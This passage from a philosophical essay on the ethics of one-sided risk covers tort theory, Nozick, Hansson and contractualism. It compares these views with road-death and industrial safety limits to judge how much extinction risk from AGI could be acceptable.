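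The simpler explanation is that the gun, the sponge and the drunk driver all put a life in danger. Hurd would say that this shows only that the people responsible may be culpable. Courts have generally not awarded damages for risk alone, which gives her view some support. Even David Rosenberg, who defends claims by people exposed to a hazard but not yet harmed, argues in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases* that deterrence is the strongest, and perhaps the only, justification for such claims.

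Hurd admits that one case is easier to explain with Fletcher's theory. A court in Washington State held a health provider liable for diagnosing a patient's lung cancer late, even though he would probably have died within five years anyway. The provider's negligence had reduced his chance of survival, and the court seemed to be making the provider pay for that risk. But the risk was not harmless, because the patient did die, though nobody could prove that the negligence caused his death.

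The reciprocity test can still apply whichever answer is right. If Hurd is right, an unrealised risk gives nobody a claim for damages. But people still have to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and a risk's size and one-sidedness may help show that taking it is culpable.

### Who could avoid the risk, and who gains from it

Even a clear comparison of two risks is useful only if the difference between them matters morally. Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers whether fairness, standing or causation could make it matter, and finds no compelling rationale. He argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity.

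Slavny's 2023 book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* states these ideas as two principles, which Fornaroli summarises in the review *Making Up for What?*. Under the Benefit Principle, people bear the costs of an accident in proportion to what they gain from the risky activity. Under the Avoidance Principle, the costs fall on whoever could have avoided the risk more cheaply.

Two variations on Fletcher's aviation example show why these principles are appealing. Suppose a volunteer pilot flies medicine to a remote village and, despite taking every care, crashes into a house. The villagers pose no danger to the plane, so the pilot must pay under the reciprocity test. It seems fairer for the villagers to share the cost, since they get all the benefit. Or suppose a man builds a greenhouse at the end of an existing runway, although he has an equally good site elsewhere. The greenhouse doesn't endanger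 the planes, but he could have avoided the danger they pose to it by using the other site, so he has a weak claim against a careful pilot.

These examples show that other considerations can outweigh nonreciprocity, but not that it has no weight. To test that, we need a case where the other considerations are equal. Suppose the owner of a reservoir and a farmer downhill share the water equally. Either could prevent flood damage for the same price, the owner by strengthening the dam or the farmer by building a wall. Neither does, and the dam bursts. Slavny's two principles favour neither of them, which suggests that they should split the loss equally. Yet it seems plausible that the owner should pay more than half, because the reservoir endangered the farm and nothing on the farm endangered the reservoir. This is only an intuition, and Slavny might say that it comes from some other feature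 of the case, such as the owner's control over the dam.

Fornaroli asks why Slavny doesn't also have a principle that whoever is best able to pay should do so. If the aim is simply to share burdens fairly, it's hard to see why a rich party should not pay more. Fletcher's answer is that liability must depend on what people have done, not on who they are, and Keating (1997) agrees in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*. On this view, liability can depend on whether one party endangered the other, but not on how rich they are.

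### Why efficiency does not answer the complaint

An economist might reject all these principles and choose whichever rule does the most good overall. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, shows what this can involve. A community of 100 people is choosing between two tort rules. Rule 1 makes everyone better off by one unit of welfare, for a total of 100. Rule 2 makes 99 people better off by 1.1 units and one person worse off by eight, for a total of

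99 × 1.1 − 8 = 100.9.

Someone who cares only about the total will choose Rule 2, even though everyone would agree to Rule 1, because their agreement doesn't change the total.

Under Rule 2, the 99 winners could compensate the loser. Together they gain 9.9 units more than under Rule 1, and nine units would leave the loser as well off as under Rule 1. But standard cost-benefit analysis requires only that the winners could compensate the loser, not that they do. If they don't, the loser can reasonably complain, and the net gain of 0.9 units does not refute that complaint.

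Keating makes a similar argument about accidents, which Zipursky (2004) describes in *Rawls in Tort Theory*. Keating starts from the fact that luck largely determines which of the people exposed to a risk gets hurt. The injury may ruin that person's life, and savings for other people don't make up for it. Keating would therefore spread the cost among those who benefit from the activity, even if this is less efficient. He also puts safety before money when choosing precautions. For example, a reasonable person would not leave a critical safety device out of a car merely because millions of buyers would pay for it and only a few would ever need it.

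Keating argues in part that serious physical harm takes away abilities people need whatever their plans, while the value of most benefits depends on what a person wants to do. Slavny (2024), in *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law*, agrees that fairness and distribution matter to liability, but cautions that people who judge actions by their consequences can accept at least some of Keating's theory. Keating's argument is therefore stronger against adding up costs in dollars than against every way of weighing consequences.

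In *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, Geistfeld (2003) describes a proof by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that a "fair" tort rule can leave everyone worse off than the rule that maximises welfare. Geistfeld argues that this need not happen if the fair rule protects a right to physical security. But it can happen with Fletcher's test. If strict liability would make both mill owners' reservoirs safer, the test leaves both owners worse off, and it would be odd to refuse them a rule they both want on the grounds that their risks are reciprocal.

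Keating and Geistfeld defend the importance of fairness more than they defend Fletcher's way of measuring it. In Geistfeld's example, the person who loses might be just as dangerous as everyone else. Keating thinks reciprocity does little to justify making businesses pay for the accidents typical of their work, which is the kind of liability he most wants to defend. All that remains of the test is a comparison, based on stated evidence, of how likely each party is to harm the other and how badly. A large difference is a reason to hold the more dangerous party responsible, but courts and governments must weigh it against other reasons, including who could have avoided the risk, who benefits and whether another rule would be better for everyone.

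### When the harm would be everyone's death

How we sort risks hardly matters if one party might kill everybody, because no sensible way of counting them would make the two sides' risks equal. Suppose that in a country of 100 million people, each driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody in a given year. If the danger is spread evenly, the chance that a particular driver kills a particular person is about one in a trillion. Someone whose project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone that year therefore imposes a risk on each driver a million times greater than the driver imposes in return.

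Hurd's argument about harmless risks also matters less, because nobody could sue after extinction, so any objection has to come before anyone knows the outcome. Hurd can still say that the risk wrongs nobody unless the harm occurs, but she accepts that taking a risk can be culpable, and that is enough to raise the question of whether someone should stop the project. Keating's condition, that people may impose a risk if they repair the harm, can't help the person imposing this one, because compensation could not undo any of the harm. Slavny's book includes a similar condition, and Fornaroli reports that harms are easier to justify when compensation can undo them completely.

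Deciding whose estimate counts is harder for AGI because there is no accident record to consult. Someone who compares AGI with earlier software will probably estimate a tiny risk, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species may estimate a large one. This disagreement affects how strong the objection to building AGI is more than it affects which party imposes the greater risk, because one in a million and the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers are both far above one in a trillion. To reverse the comparison, someone would need to be almost certain that AGI could not kill everyone.

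Slavny's considerations still apply, although they may support different conclusions. Ordinary people cannot practically avoid a global catastrophe, which strengthens their complaint against whoever creates the risk. But a technology that endangers everyone might also benefit everyone, and comparing only the risks leaves out those benefits.

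## Philosophical accounts of fair background risk

Fletcher designed his test for courts deciding who should pay after an accident. Philosophers have mostly asked the earlier question of when people may create a danger at all. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates their disagreement with an example in which parts occasionally fall off planes in flight, which no amount of maintenance can entirely prevent. Ten million people live under the flight paths but never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of severe injury from falling debris. Debris will therefore injure about ten of them, and if the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one injury is 99.995%. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm while tilling his field.

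Fletcher would award Jeb damages, because nothing Jeb does endangers the planes. But that doesn't settle whether airlines may fly over him at all. For Robert Nozick, the answer depends on whether money can make up for the harm; for Hansson, on whether Jeb gains from the arrangement; and for contractualist philosophers, on whether anyone in Jeb's position could reasonably object. Yunmeng Cai, also a contractualist, adds a requirement about who pays.

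### Paying for the harm

Nozick, a libertarian, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of harming someone still violates that person's rights. He doubted that a probability threshold could answer this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that people who believe in strong rights think stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. If they set no minimum size for certain harms, a minimum probability for uncertain harms looks arbitrary. A threshold alone also leaves out the risk's purpose, which matters because a one-in-a-million chance of death may be acceptable for a vaccine but not for a prank.

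Nozick would instead permit some risky acts on condition that whoever imposes the risk compensates the victims. Compensation is full only if it leaves the victim "no worse off than he otherwise would have been", which is a high standard. Endörfer supposes that this would take $500,000 for Jeb's arm. With about ten victims, the airlines would expect to pay $5 million, which is very little compared with the value of air travel. This is the best case for Nozick's approach, because passengers can fly, nobody ends up worse off, and the airlines don't have to ask ten million people for permission.

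Fear is one limit on the approach. Someone may dread losing an arm even if they know they would be fully compensated, which Nozick called "free-floating fear". This fear also affects people whom the debris never hits, and they get nothing if only the injured are paid. The fear of falling plane parts is probably slight, but fear of a danger that people think about every day could be a serious harm in itself.

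Nozick used risk and fear to explain why a community may forbid some activities outright. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) describes his example of people who refuse to join the dominant protection agency in their area and enforce their rights themselves. Their neighbours face the danger of open conflict, or at least the fear of it, so the agency may stop them, but it must compensate them for what they lose. People who create a risk may therefore have to compensate those they harm, while people who have to give up a risky activity for others' safety may be owed compensation themselves.

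No payment can leave a dead person no worse off, so if the debris killed Jeb, the airlines could not meet Nozick's condition. Applied strictly, the condition rules out every activity that will foreseeably kill someone who has not agreed to the danger, including most road traffic.

Compensation also requires knowing whom to pay, which Hansson shows can be difficult. Suppose a chemical gives five out of 1,000 exposed people a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so everyone can tell who the victims are. A different chemical raises leukaemia cases in a group of 1,000 from about ten to about 15. It also harms five people, but nobody can tell which of the 15 patients they are. The manufacturer could give each patient a third of full compensation, but that would leave the real victims with far too little. If a chemical raised lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, researchers could not distinguish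 the increase from chance, so no victim could show that there was any harm to compensate.

Even when full compensation is possible, it does not always make a risk acceptable. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people load five chambers of a six-chamber revolver, aim it at someone's legs and pull the trigger once, so long as they pay in full for any injury. The rule would be outrageous, even though the victims would end up no worse off by Nozick's definition. We therefore need an account of which risks people may impose if they compensate for any harm.

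### Exchanging risks for benefits

Hansson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on risk, proposes an account of fair background risk. He starts with a prima facie right against exposure to risk, which other considerations can override. An absolute right would lead to paralysis, so he has to say when exceptions apply, which he calls the "exemption problem". McCarthy would override the right for any good enough reason. Hansson is stricter and considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", where "her" refers to the person exposed. He later wrote a book on the subject, *The Ethics of Risk* (2013).

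In the simplest exchange, drivers impose similar risks on one another and each gets the benefit of driving. This is Fletcher's reciprocity with a benefit added. Hansson thinks modern life is too complicated for people always to exchange the same kinds of risks and benefits, so he also allows exchanges between different kinds.

Suppose a blind woman never drives. She poses hardly any danger to motorists, so under Fletcher's test they impose a nonreciprocal risk on her. But lorries bring food to her local shop, and an ambulance will come if she falls ill. On Hansson's account, these benefits can justify exposing her to that risk. She still gains less from the roads than drivers do. Hansson suggests that a fair system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities that arise from disease and disability, and free bus travel might be one way to do this.

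Widening reciprocity in this way can also make a risk harder to justify. Suppose two factories expose each other's workers to the same toxic fumes, and neither group of workers gains anything from the process that produces the fumes. The risks are reciprocal, so Fletcher would leave each group to bear its own losses, but on Hansson's account both groups have a complaint.

The account is attractive mainly because it gives each person a reason, based on their own interests, to accept a risk. The passengers on Fletcher's cheap but unreliable streetcar could justify it to an injured bystander only by showing that the bystander gains too, perhaps because the streetcar keeps traffic off the road outside the bystander's house. The passengers' total savings on fares would not be enough.

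Jeb has no use for planes, which makes him a hard case for Hansson. If the relevant system is air travel, it does not benefit him, and the flights violate his right. If the system is everything his society does, including its roads, courts and hospitals, he probably benefits overall and the flights are acceptable. But then nearly any risk would be acceptable, because few outweigh all the benefits of living in a society. A company could justify dumping toxic waste beside Jeb's farm by pointing out that he has access to hospitals. Fletcher had the same difficulty with the size of a community of risk.

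The requirement that the system be equitable may help here. The hospital would exist whether or not the company dumped its waste, so Jeb does not receive it in exchange. A more careful version of Hansson's account would count only the benefits that depend on the risky practice. Jeb would then lose from air travel unless somebody paid him, and the payment could be very small if it only had to cover a one-in-a-million risk. Whether a small payment is enough depends on whether we judge his advantage before or after the accident.

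### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Contractualists have argued about that question for more than two decades. Their view comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection to a principle must be based on what it would mean for someone in a particular position, and different people's objections cannot be added together. It is unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to the discomfort, so killing him would be wrong no matter how many people it spared.

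According to *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018), contractualists think a risk must be acceptable to the person who bears it, and that benefits to other people cannot outweigh that person's objection. This does not give everyone a veto, because for Scanlon the objection must be one that someone in a certain position has good reason to make, which excludes refusing out of spite.

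Contractualists disagree about whether people exposed to a risk of death may object only to the risk, or to the death itself. Ex ante contractualists discount the harm by how unlikely it is to happen to each person. Ex post contractualists consider the expected outcome instead, so they give full weight to the objection of an unknown person if somebody will almost certainly die. Both groups make this judgment before anyone knows who will die.

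Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Vaccine 1 will save all of them but leave each with a permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about 1,000 children will die. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a healthy life, 8 to life with a paralysed leg and 0 to death. The expected value for each child is 8 with Vaccine 1, and with Vaccine 2 it is

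0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

Before anyone knows the outcome, Vaccine 2 is better for every child, so an ex ante contractualist chooses it. Frick defends this choice by considering one child alone. If Ann were the only patient, anyone who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each of them, including those who die, that we had acted in their best interests.

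An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1. Some children will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2 who would have lived with Vaccine 1, and each of them loses 8. The most any child loses by getting Vaccine 1 is 2. The larger loss determines the choice, so a million children end up with a paralysed leg, although each had better prospects with Vaccine 2.

This seems even harder to accept if Vaccine 2 fails only once in a million cases. Its expected value for each child is 9.99999. If 10,000 children receive it, the chance that at least one dies is about 1%. With a million children the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is 99.995%. Each child has the same prospects in all three programmes, yet an ex post contractualist may object to the largest and accept the smallest.

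It is also unclear when the objection begins to apply. Endörfer, who defends the ex post version, counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people has about a 1/*n* chance of suffering it. He treats this as equivalent to near certainty that at least one person will be harmed. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%, as it was for the million children.

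In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, James (2012) gives one reason scale might matter. A person driving to the shop can ignore the tiny chance of killing someone on the way, but a regulator who knows about thousands of such trips should perhaps take that chance into account. This explains why governments should look for safer vaccines and better road rules, but not why a child should miss out on the better vaccine because many other children need it too.

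### Small risks that are certain to kill someone

Contractualists find these cases hard because they refuse to add up benefits across people. Suppose the falling debris kills people instead of injuring them. A utilitarian can weigh ten deaths against the benefits to every passenger. An ex post contractualist has to compare one death with what one passenger would lose by not flying, and death is much worse no matter how many passengers there are.

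Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that really do avoid adding up harms across people would "rule out all action" if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Endörfer thinks this goes too far, because an ex post contractualist can discount harms that are unlikely to happen to anybody. He would also let ambulances break traffic rules if this saves more people than it kills, since the people on each side have equally strong objections and the extra lives saved can break the tie. But he accepts that the view is demanding, and writes that perhaps we should not have flight paths over residential areas, or speed limits that are almost certain to lead to deaths, unless compensation is possible. Some people will consider this a good reason to reject ex post contractualism.

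The ex ante version avoids these restrictions, but it may bring back the adding up of different people's claims that contractualists reject. James, who favours it, acknowledges the worry that it could become cost-benefit analysis under another name. Rüger supports this objection with an example in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta's box is made of ordinary glass and the other 25 of heavy glass. We can fire one shot at Zeta, which will kill her, or one at each of the other boxes, which will leave 25 people disfigured but otherwise well, at 9.5 on the scale from 0 to 10. If we refuse to choose, everyone dies. A contractualist saves Zeta, because her objection is by far the strongest.

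Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. If the villain fires at the weak box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of dying, for an expected value of 10 × 25/26, or about 9.62. If he fires at the other 25, each hostage's expected value is (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26, or about 9.52. An ex ante contractualist would therefore permit him to fire at the weak box and kill whoever is inside. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, and finds that ex ante contractualism here lets 25 minor injuries outweigh a death.

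This objection is serious but perhaps not decisive. Behind opaque glass, all 26 hostages would choose the single shot if they cared only about their own prospects, so saving the unknown person means overruling everybody, including the person we save. Once someone knows that Zeta is in the weak box, Zeta has a reason to object that the others lack. Scanlon first defended the ex post approach but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

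Societies treat known and unknown victims differently. Hansson notes that they spend much more per life on trapped miners and heart transplant patients than on prevention, although the suffering seems to be the same. Frick's theory would justify at least some of this preference for identifiable people. Rüger regards that as a further problem for the theory.

Neither version works well for disasters in which everyone dies together. Suppose a dam has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting and drowning all ten million people downstream. The expected number of deaths (ten) and each person's risk are the same as for the fatal debris, so an ex ante contractualist would find the dam no more objectionable than the planes. An ex post contractualist might find it less objectionable, because the chance that anyone will drown is only one in a million, so no death is foreseeable.

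Many people would think the dam is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry criticises a similar feature of expected utility theory, which requires us to prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths to a 1 in 1,000 chance of one. The entry says that a special aversion to large disasters is a common form of caution, and that a moral theory should at least permit it. Contractualism can hardly accommodate this aversion, because it allows people to object only on their own behalf. A resident might object that the flood would also destroy their family and town, but only if contractualists count those losses as personal.

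### Sharing the losses

Cai (2022) argues in *Just Social Risk Imposition and the Demand for Fair Risk Sharing* that many risks people treat as given are by-products of how a society chooses to organise itself, and that the society must therefore justify them to the people who face them. Cai proposes a compensation principle under which the victims of a risk must receive compensation and everyone who benefits from the risk should share the cost, for example through social insurance.

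Cai asks for less than Nozick, because the payment must reduce the harm to a reasonable extent but need not cancel it. A related thesis, *Risk and justice* (Cai 2023), holds that exposing people to risk sets back their interest in autonomy, so they have a complaint even before anyone gets hurt. This is close to Oberdiek's view that a risk takes away safe options.

Cai's principle also differs from Fletcher's by dividing the cost of damage among everyone who gains, including the passengers, rather than charging only the pilot or the plane's owner. This makes little difference for a commercial airline, which can pass the cost on to passengers by raising its fares. It matters more for a volunteer who crashes while flying medicine to a village, because the villagers would help pay for the damage.

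The demand for sharing is strongest when one group gets the benefits and another gets only the danger. Endörfer calls the second group "net losers", people who can expect to be worse off if society permits the activity. The people under the flight paths are an example. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) similarly argues for standards that protect those who would otherwise lose and for redirecting some of the benefits to them.

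But it would cost little to make sure that nobody expects to lose. A one-in-a-million risk of a $500,000 injury has an expected cost of 50 cents. If the airlines gave 51 cents to everyone under the flight paths, none of them would lose in expectation. The payments would total $5.1 million, about as much as compensating the ten victims in full, but Jeb, who lost an arm, would receive only 51 cents.

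Endörfer thinks that it would be callous to tell Jeb that nobody owes him anything more, and that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why. They judge each arrangement by people's prospects, and a small payment in advance can improve those prospects as much as a promise of $500,000 if they are injured.

An ex ante contractualist might reply, borrowing a point from Cai, that guaranteed compensation also reduces people's fear. Endörfer answers that the fear of such a small risk must be small too, so another small payment could offset it. He makes a similar point about people who dislike risking large losses. If they wanted $5 each instead of 50 cents, the total would be $50 million, ten times the expected cost of compensating the victims. But if 100 million passengers shared it, each would pay only 50 cents, and contractualists do not allow objections based on the total.

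Another reply is that anyone who can help Jeb without much sacrifice has a duty to do so, even if flying over him was permissible. Endörfer thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. A duty that covered only emergency treatment would leave Jeb far worse off than he needs to be. If the duty were as generous as full compensation, ex post contractualists could allow air travel too, and ex ante contractualism would lose its main advantage of prohibiting less.

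This dilemma seems weaker than Endörfer suggests, because no amount of aid helps someone who has died. The ex ante version would still permit the better vaccine, and the ex post version would still forbid it. So it seems possible to use people's prospects to judge whether a risk is permissible, and separately to require those who benefit to repair the harm afterwards when they can. This combination needs two principles instead of one, but it permits the flights and still entitles Jeb to his $500,000.

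Sharing losses works badly when people die or when many losses happen at once. Social insurance can pay for Jeb's arm because millions of uninjured people can contribute. If the dam bursts and drowns everyone downstream, the payments reach none of the victims. If it also ruins the people who were supposed to pay, even the survivors may get nothing. Endörfer adds that when compensation is too expensive, the people who must pay may have good reason to prefer a ban.

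### What a large project would have to offer

Suppose a government wants to build a dam above a valley to supply electricity to a distant city. On Nozick's approach, the government would need to be able to pay every flooded household enough to leave it no worse off, but it could not adequately compensate anyone who drowned or who lived in fear of a flood.

On Hansson's account, each person in the valley would have to gain from the arrangement, perhaps through cheap electricity, and the terms would have to be fair. A benefit to the valley as a whole would not be enough if some residents were worse off.

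A contractualist would want a justification that the resident with the strongest objection could not reasonably reject. Cai argues that people can reasonably reject a risk that is higher than necessary, so the government could not give such a justification if a safer design would produce similar benefits. Fair sharing would also rule out leaving the valley's residents net losers as a class, and would require the city's electricity users to help pay for any flood damage.

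These demands can conflict. Free electricity for life might leave every resident with better prospects, which could satisfy Hansson and an ex ante contractualist, but it would not meet Nozick's standard if the dam killed someone. None of these philosophers requires the valley to endanger the city in return, so a one-sided risk can be fair on all four accounts. But it is not enough that the city gains more than the valley loses.

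## Driving and industrial hazards as comparisons

Hansson, Nozick and the contractualists say what would make a one-sided risk fair, but not how large it may be. Engineers and regulators have often wanted a numerical limit. In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes the acceptable level of risk as perhaps "the most widely sought quantity in the management of hazardous technologies". One way to find it is to measure the risks societies already tolerate. If people tolerate the deaths on their roads, perhaps they should tolerate a similar risk from AGI.

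Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). For a world population of 8.2 billion, that is an average risk of about 1 in 7,000 for the year. The risk varies a lot between countries. Sweden had 20 deaths per million people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025*, or 1 in 50,000. The United States had about 36,600 deaths (AgriNews, 2026), or roughly 1 in 9,300 people.

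A 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, or about 71 years of road deaths at the 2025 rate. An extinction risk of about 1 in 7,000 a year would cause as many expected deaths per year as road crashes.

Some forecasts are lower. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) describes a study by Karger and colleagues that included 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. If they are right, the average person is more likely to die in traffic than in an AI catastrophe. The AI experts in the same study gave a median of 3%, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is well above the risk from traffic.

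On at least one serious estimate, AGI passes the comparison with driving. But the comparison assumes road deaths are acceptable, and the head of the WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, says none are. Governments have set a target to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030. People may tolerate a risk because they are used to it, or because they have not yet managed to reduce it.

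### How reciprocal driving is

Two careful drivers in similar cars are the standard example of a reciprocal risk. But WHO figures show that more than half of the people killed on the roads were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and nearly a third were motorcyclists. The risks that different kinds of road user impose on each other can be unequal, since a motorcyclist can easily kill a pedestrian but is unlikely to kill a lorry driver.

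Road injuries are also the leading cause of death between the ages of five and 29. A six-year-old on the pavement poses practically no danger to anyone in a car. The argument that the risks even out over a lifetime, because the child will grow up and drive, has some force if we judge by people's prospects at birth. But a child who dies at six never gets to drive, and people who are too poor or too disabled to drive can't expect the risks to even out for them.

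The balance is worse in poorer countries. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths. That is nearly eight times as many deaths per vehicle as in rich countries. The difference is probably explained in part by worse roads, older cars, and the number of people who walk or ride among the cars without owning one.

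Even drivers do not always endanger each other equally. Suppose a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car, each travelling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and lock together. The collision conserves momentum, so the wreck moves in the heavier car's direction at

(2,000 × 50 − 1,000 × 50) / 3,000 ≈ 17 km/h.

The heavier car's speed has changed by 33 km/h and the lighter car's by 67 km/h. Sudden changes in speed injure people, so the driver of the lighter car is in much more danger. That driver could remove the disadvantage by buying a heavier car, but this would put pedestrians and people in the remaining small cars at greater risk.

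Driving is therefore only partly reciprocal. The one-sided part of the risk seems to be the part people have most reason to complain about, so the fact that societies tolerate so much of it on their roads probably doesn't show that it is unimportant. Etienne Krug, a WHO director, makes a similar complaint about roads designed "as if only car drivers matter".

### Official limits on industrial risk

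Factories and power stations are a closer comparison than cars, because the people who live beside them usually pose no danger to them in return. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, sets numerical limits for such risks. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as normally unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

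A risk between these limits is "tolerable" only if someone has assessed it properly, has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, and keeps reviewing it. A company whose plant has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing each neighbour still has to install a cheap safety valve. The average risk on the world's roads, 1 in 7,000, and the American average are both above the public limit.

HSE's officials admit that these limits "rarely bite", because most industries do far better and public concern often matters more. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, which is below even the lower limit. HSE still took action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. The limits for nuclear power also do not apply to every industry because, as the British nuclear regulator ONR explains, people accept some hazards more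 readily than others.

Under a limit on each person's risk alone, the bursting dam and the falling plane parts would count the same, so HSE has a separate limit for accidents with many victims. HSE considers the risk intolerable if an industrial site has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. This figure came from a group of installations on Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements.

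Taken literally, an extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 a year would pass both tests. That is plainly the wrong result, since the second test would be treating 50 deaths and eight billion alike. The simplest way to scale it is to keep the expected number of deaths the same. The limit allows 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01 deaths a year, and for 8.2 billion people this means a probability of

0.01 / 8,200,000,000, or about 1 in 820 billion a year.

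Nobody could show that an AI project met such a standard, and HSE warns that its criterion may not suit even burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. But the calculation shows how much depends on whether a regulator considers each person's risk or the size of the disaster.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares a new risk with the ones people already face. Under a 1986 policy, a normally operating nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. If their yearly risk of dying from cancer due to other causes is 1 in 500, the plant may add at most 1 in 500,000.

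One could apply the same rule to extinction. The superforecasters in Karger's study put the chance that nuclear technology would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. If nuclear technology were the main other extinction risk, the rule would allow AI to add 0.1% of that risk, or 1 in 100 million a year. The same forecasters' estimate for AI is about 5,000 times that limit. Their figures are guesses, and the NRC did not design its rule for this purpose, but only a very large error would close the gap.

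The figures also matter less to HSE when nobody can find control measures that people could be confident would work in practice. It will then consider banning the activity. In 1967, for example, Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer and is very hard to contain. If Mandel is right that there is no reliable method for keeping an AGI's goals in line with human goals, AGI is more like the banned chemical than a well-run factory.

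### Voluntary and involuntary risks

HSE allows workers ten times as much risk as the public, presumably because workers have some choice and get paid. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. He inferred this from accident statistics, assuming that Americans' past behaviour revealed lasting preferences. He also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

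Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed Starr's data in *Revealed Preferences* and found little support for precise figures. His ratio, if right, would support a very strict standard for AGI, since hardly anybody chooses to be exposed to it. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. The position of the last point was arbitrary because he had not assigned natural hazards any benefit. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted a new curve to the other three, risk rose with the sixth power of benefit, compared with the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates them.

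The points themselves were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much smaller the economy would be without it. Otway and Cohen used the sales of the utility industry instead and got no more than $100. They claimed only that a reasonable change of method could move a point a long way, not that their figure was the right one.

Putting motor vehicles on the involuntary curve is also odd, because they can belong on either curve depending on whose risk we are considering. Driving to a friend's house is voluntary, driving to a job that no bus serves is less so, and walking beside a busy road to get to school is hardly voluntary.

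A deeper problem is that behaviour shows what people put up with, often while knowing little about the danger. When psychologists later asked people directly which risks they found acceptable, many thought the existing levels were too high, which counts against the idea that society had already found a balance it was happy with. Otway and Cohen still accepted that people care about whether they can control or avoid a risk. That part of Starr's finding seems safe, and it is a reason to hold AGI to a stricter standard than dangerous sports, but it doesn't establish the factor of 1,000 as a law of human behaviour.

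### The Faust parameter

Some people have proposed risk limits for AI itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* (2023) while working at OpenAI. In it, he imagines AI systems that discover the true theory of quantum gravity or explain what came before the Big Bang. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He says his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2%.

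This is a limit on what he would accept, though he has given a similar figure as a forecast. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalls giving about a 2% chance to one classic scenario, in which an AI destroys humanity while pursuing some trivial goal such as making paperclips. He jokes that he took the geometric mean of the 50% that some of his friends would consider sane and the 0.1% that the others would. He thinks an existential catastrophe in which AI plays some part is much more likely.

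A 2% chance of death is a very high limit for a risk imposed on others. It is 200 times the yearly risk that HSE would normally allow an industry to impose on a member of the public, and many people may not much want the benefit. A physicist might gladly take that chance to understand quantum gravity, but a farmer with no interest in physics would be taking it for the physicist's sake.

Häggström has a different worry, which is that companies might apply the limit to one model at a time. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 35 releases is

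1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 50.7%,

so humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

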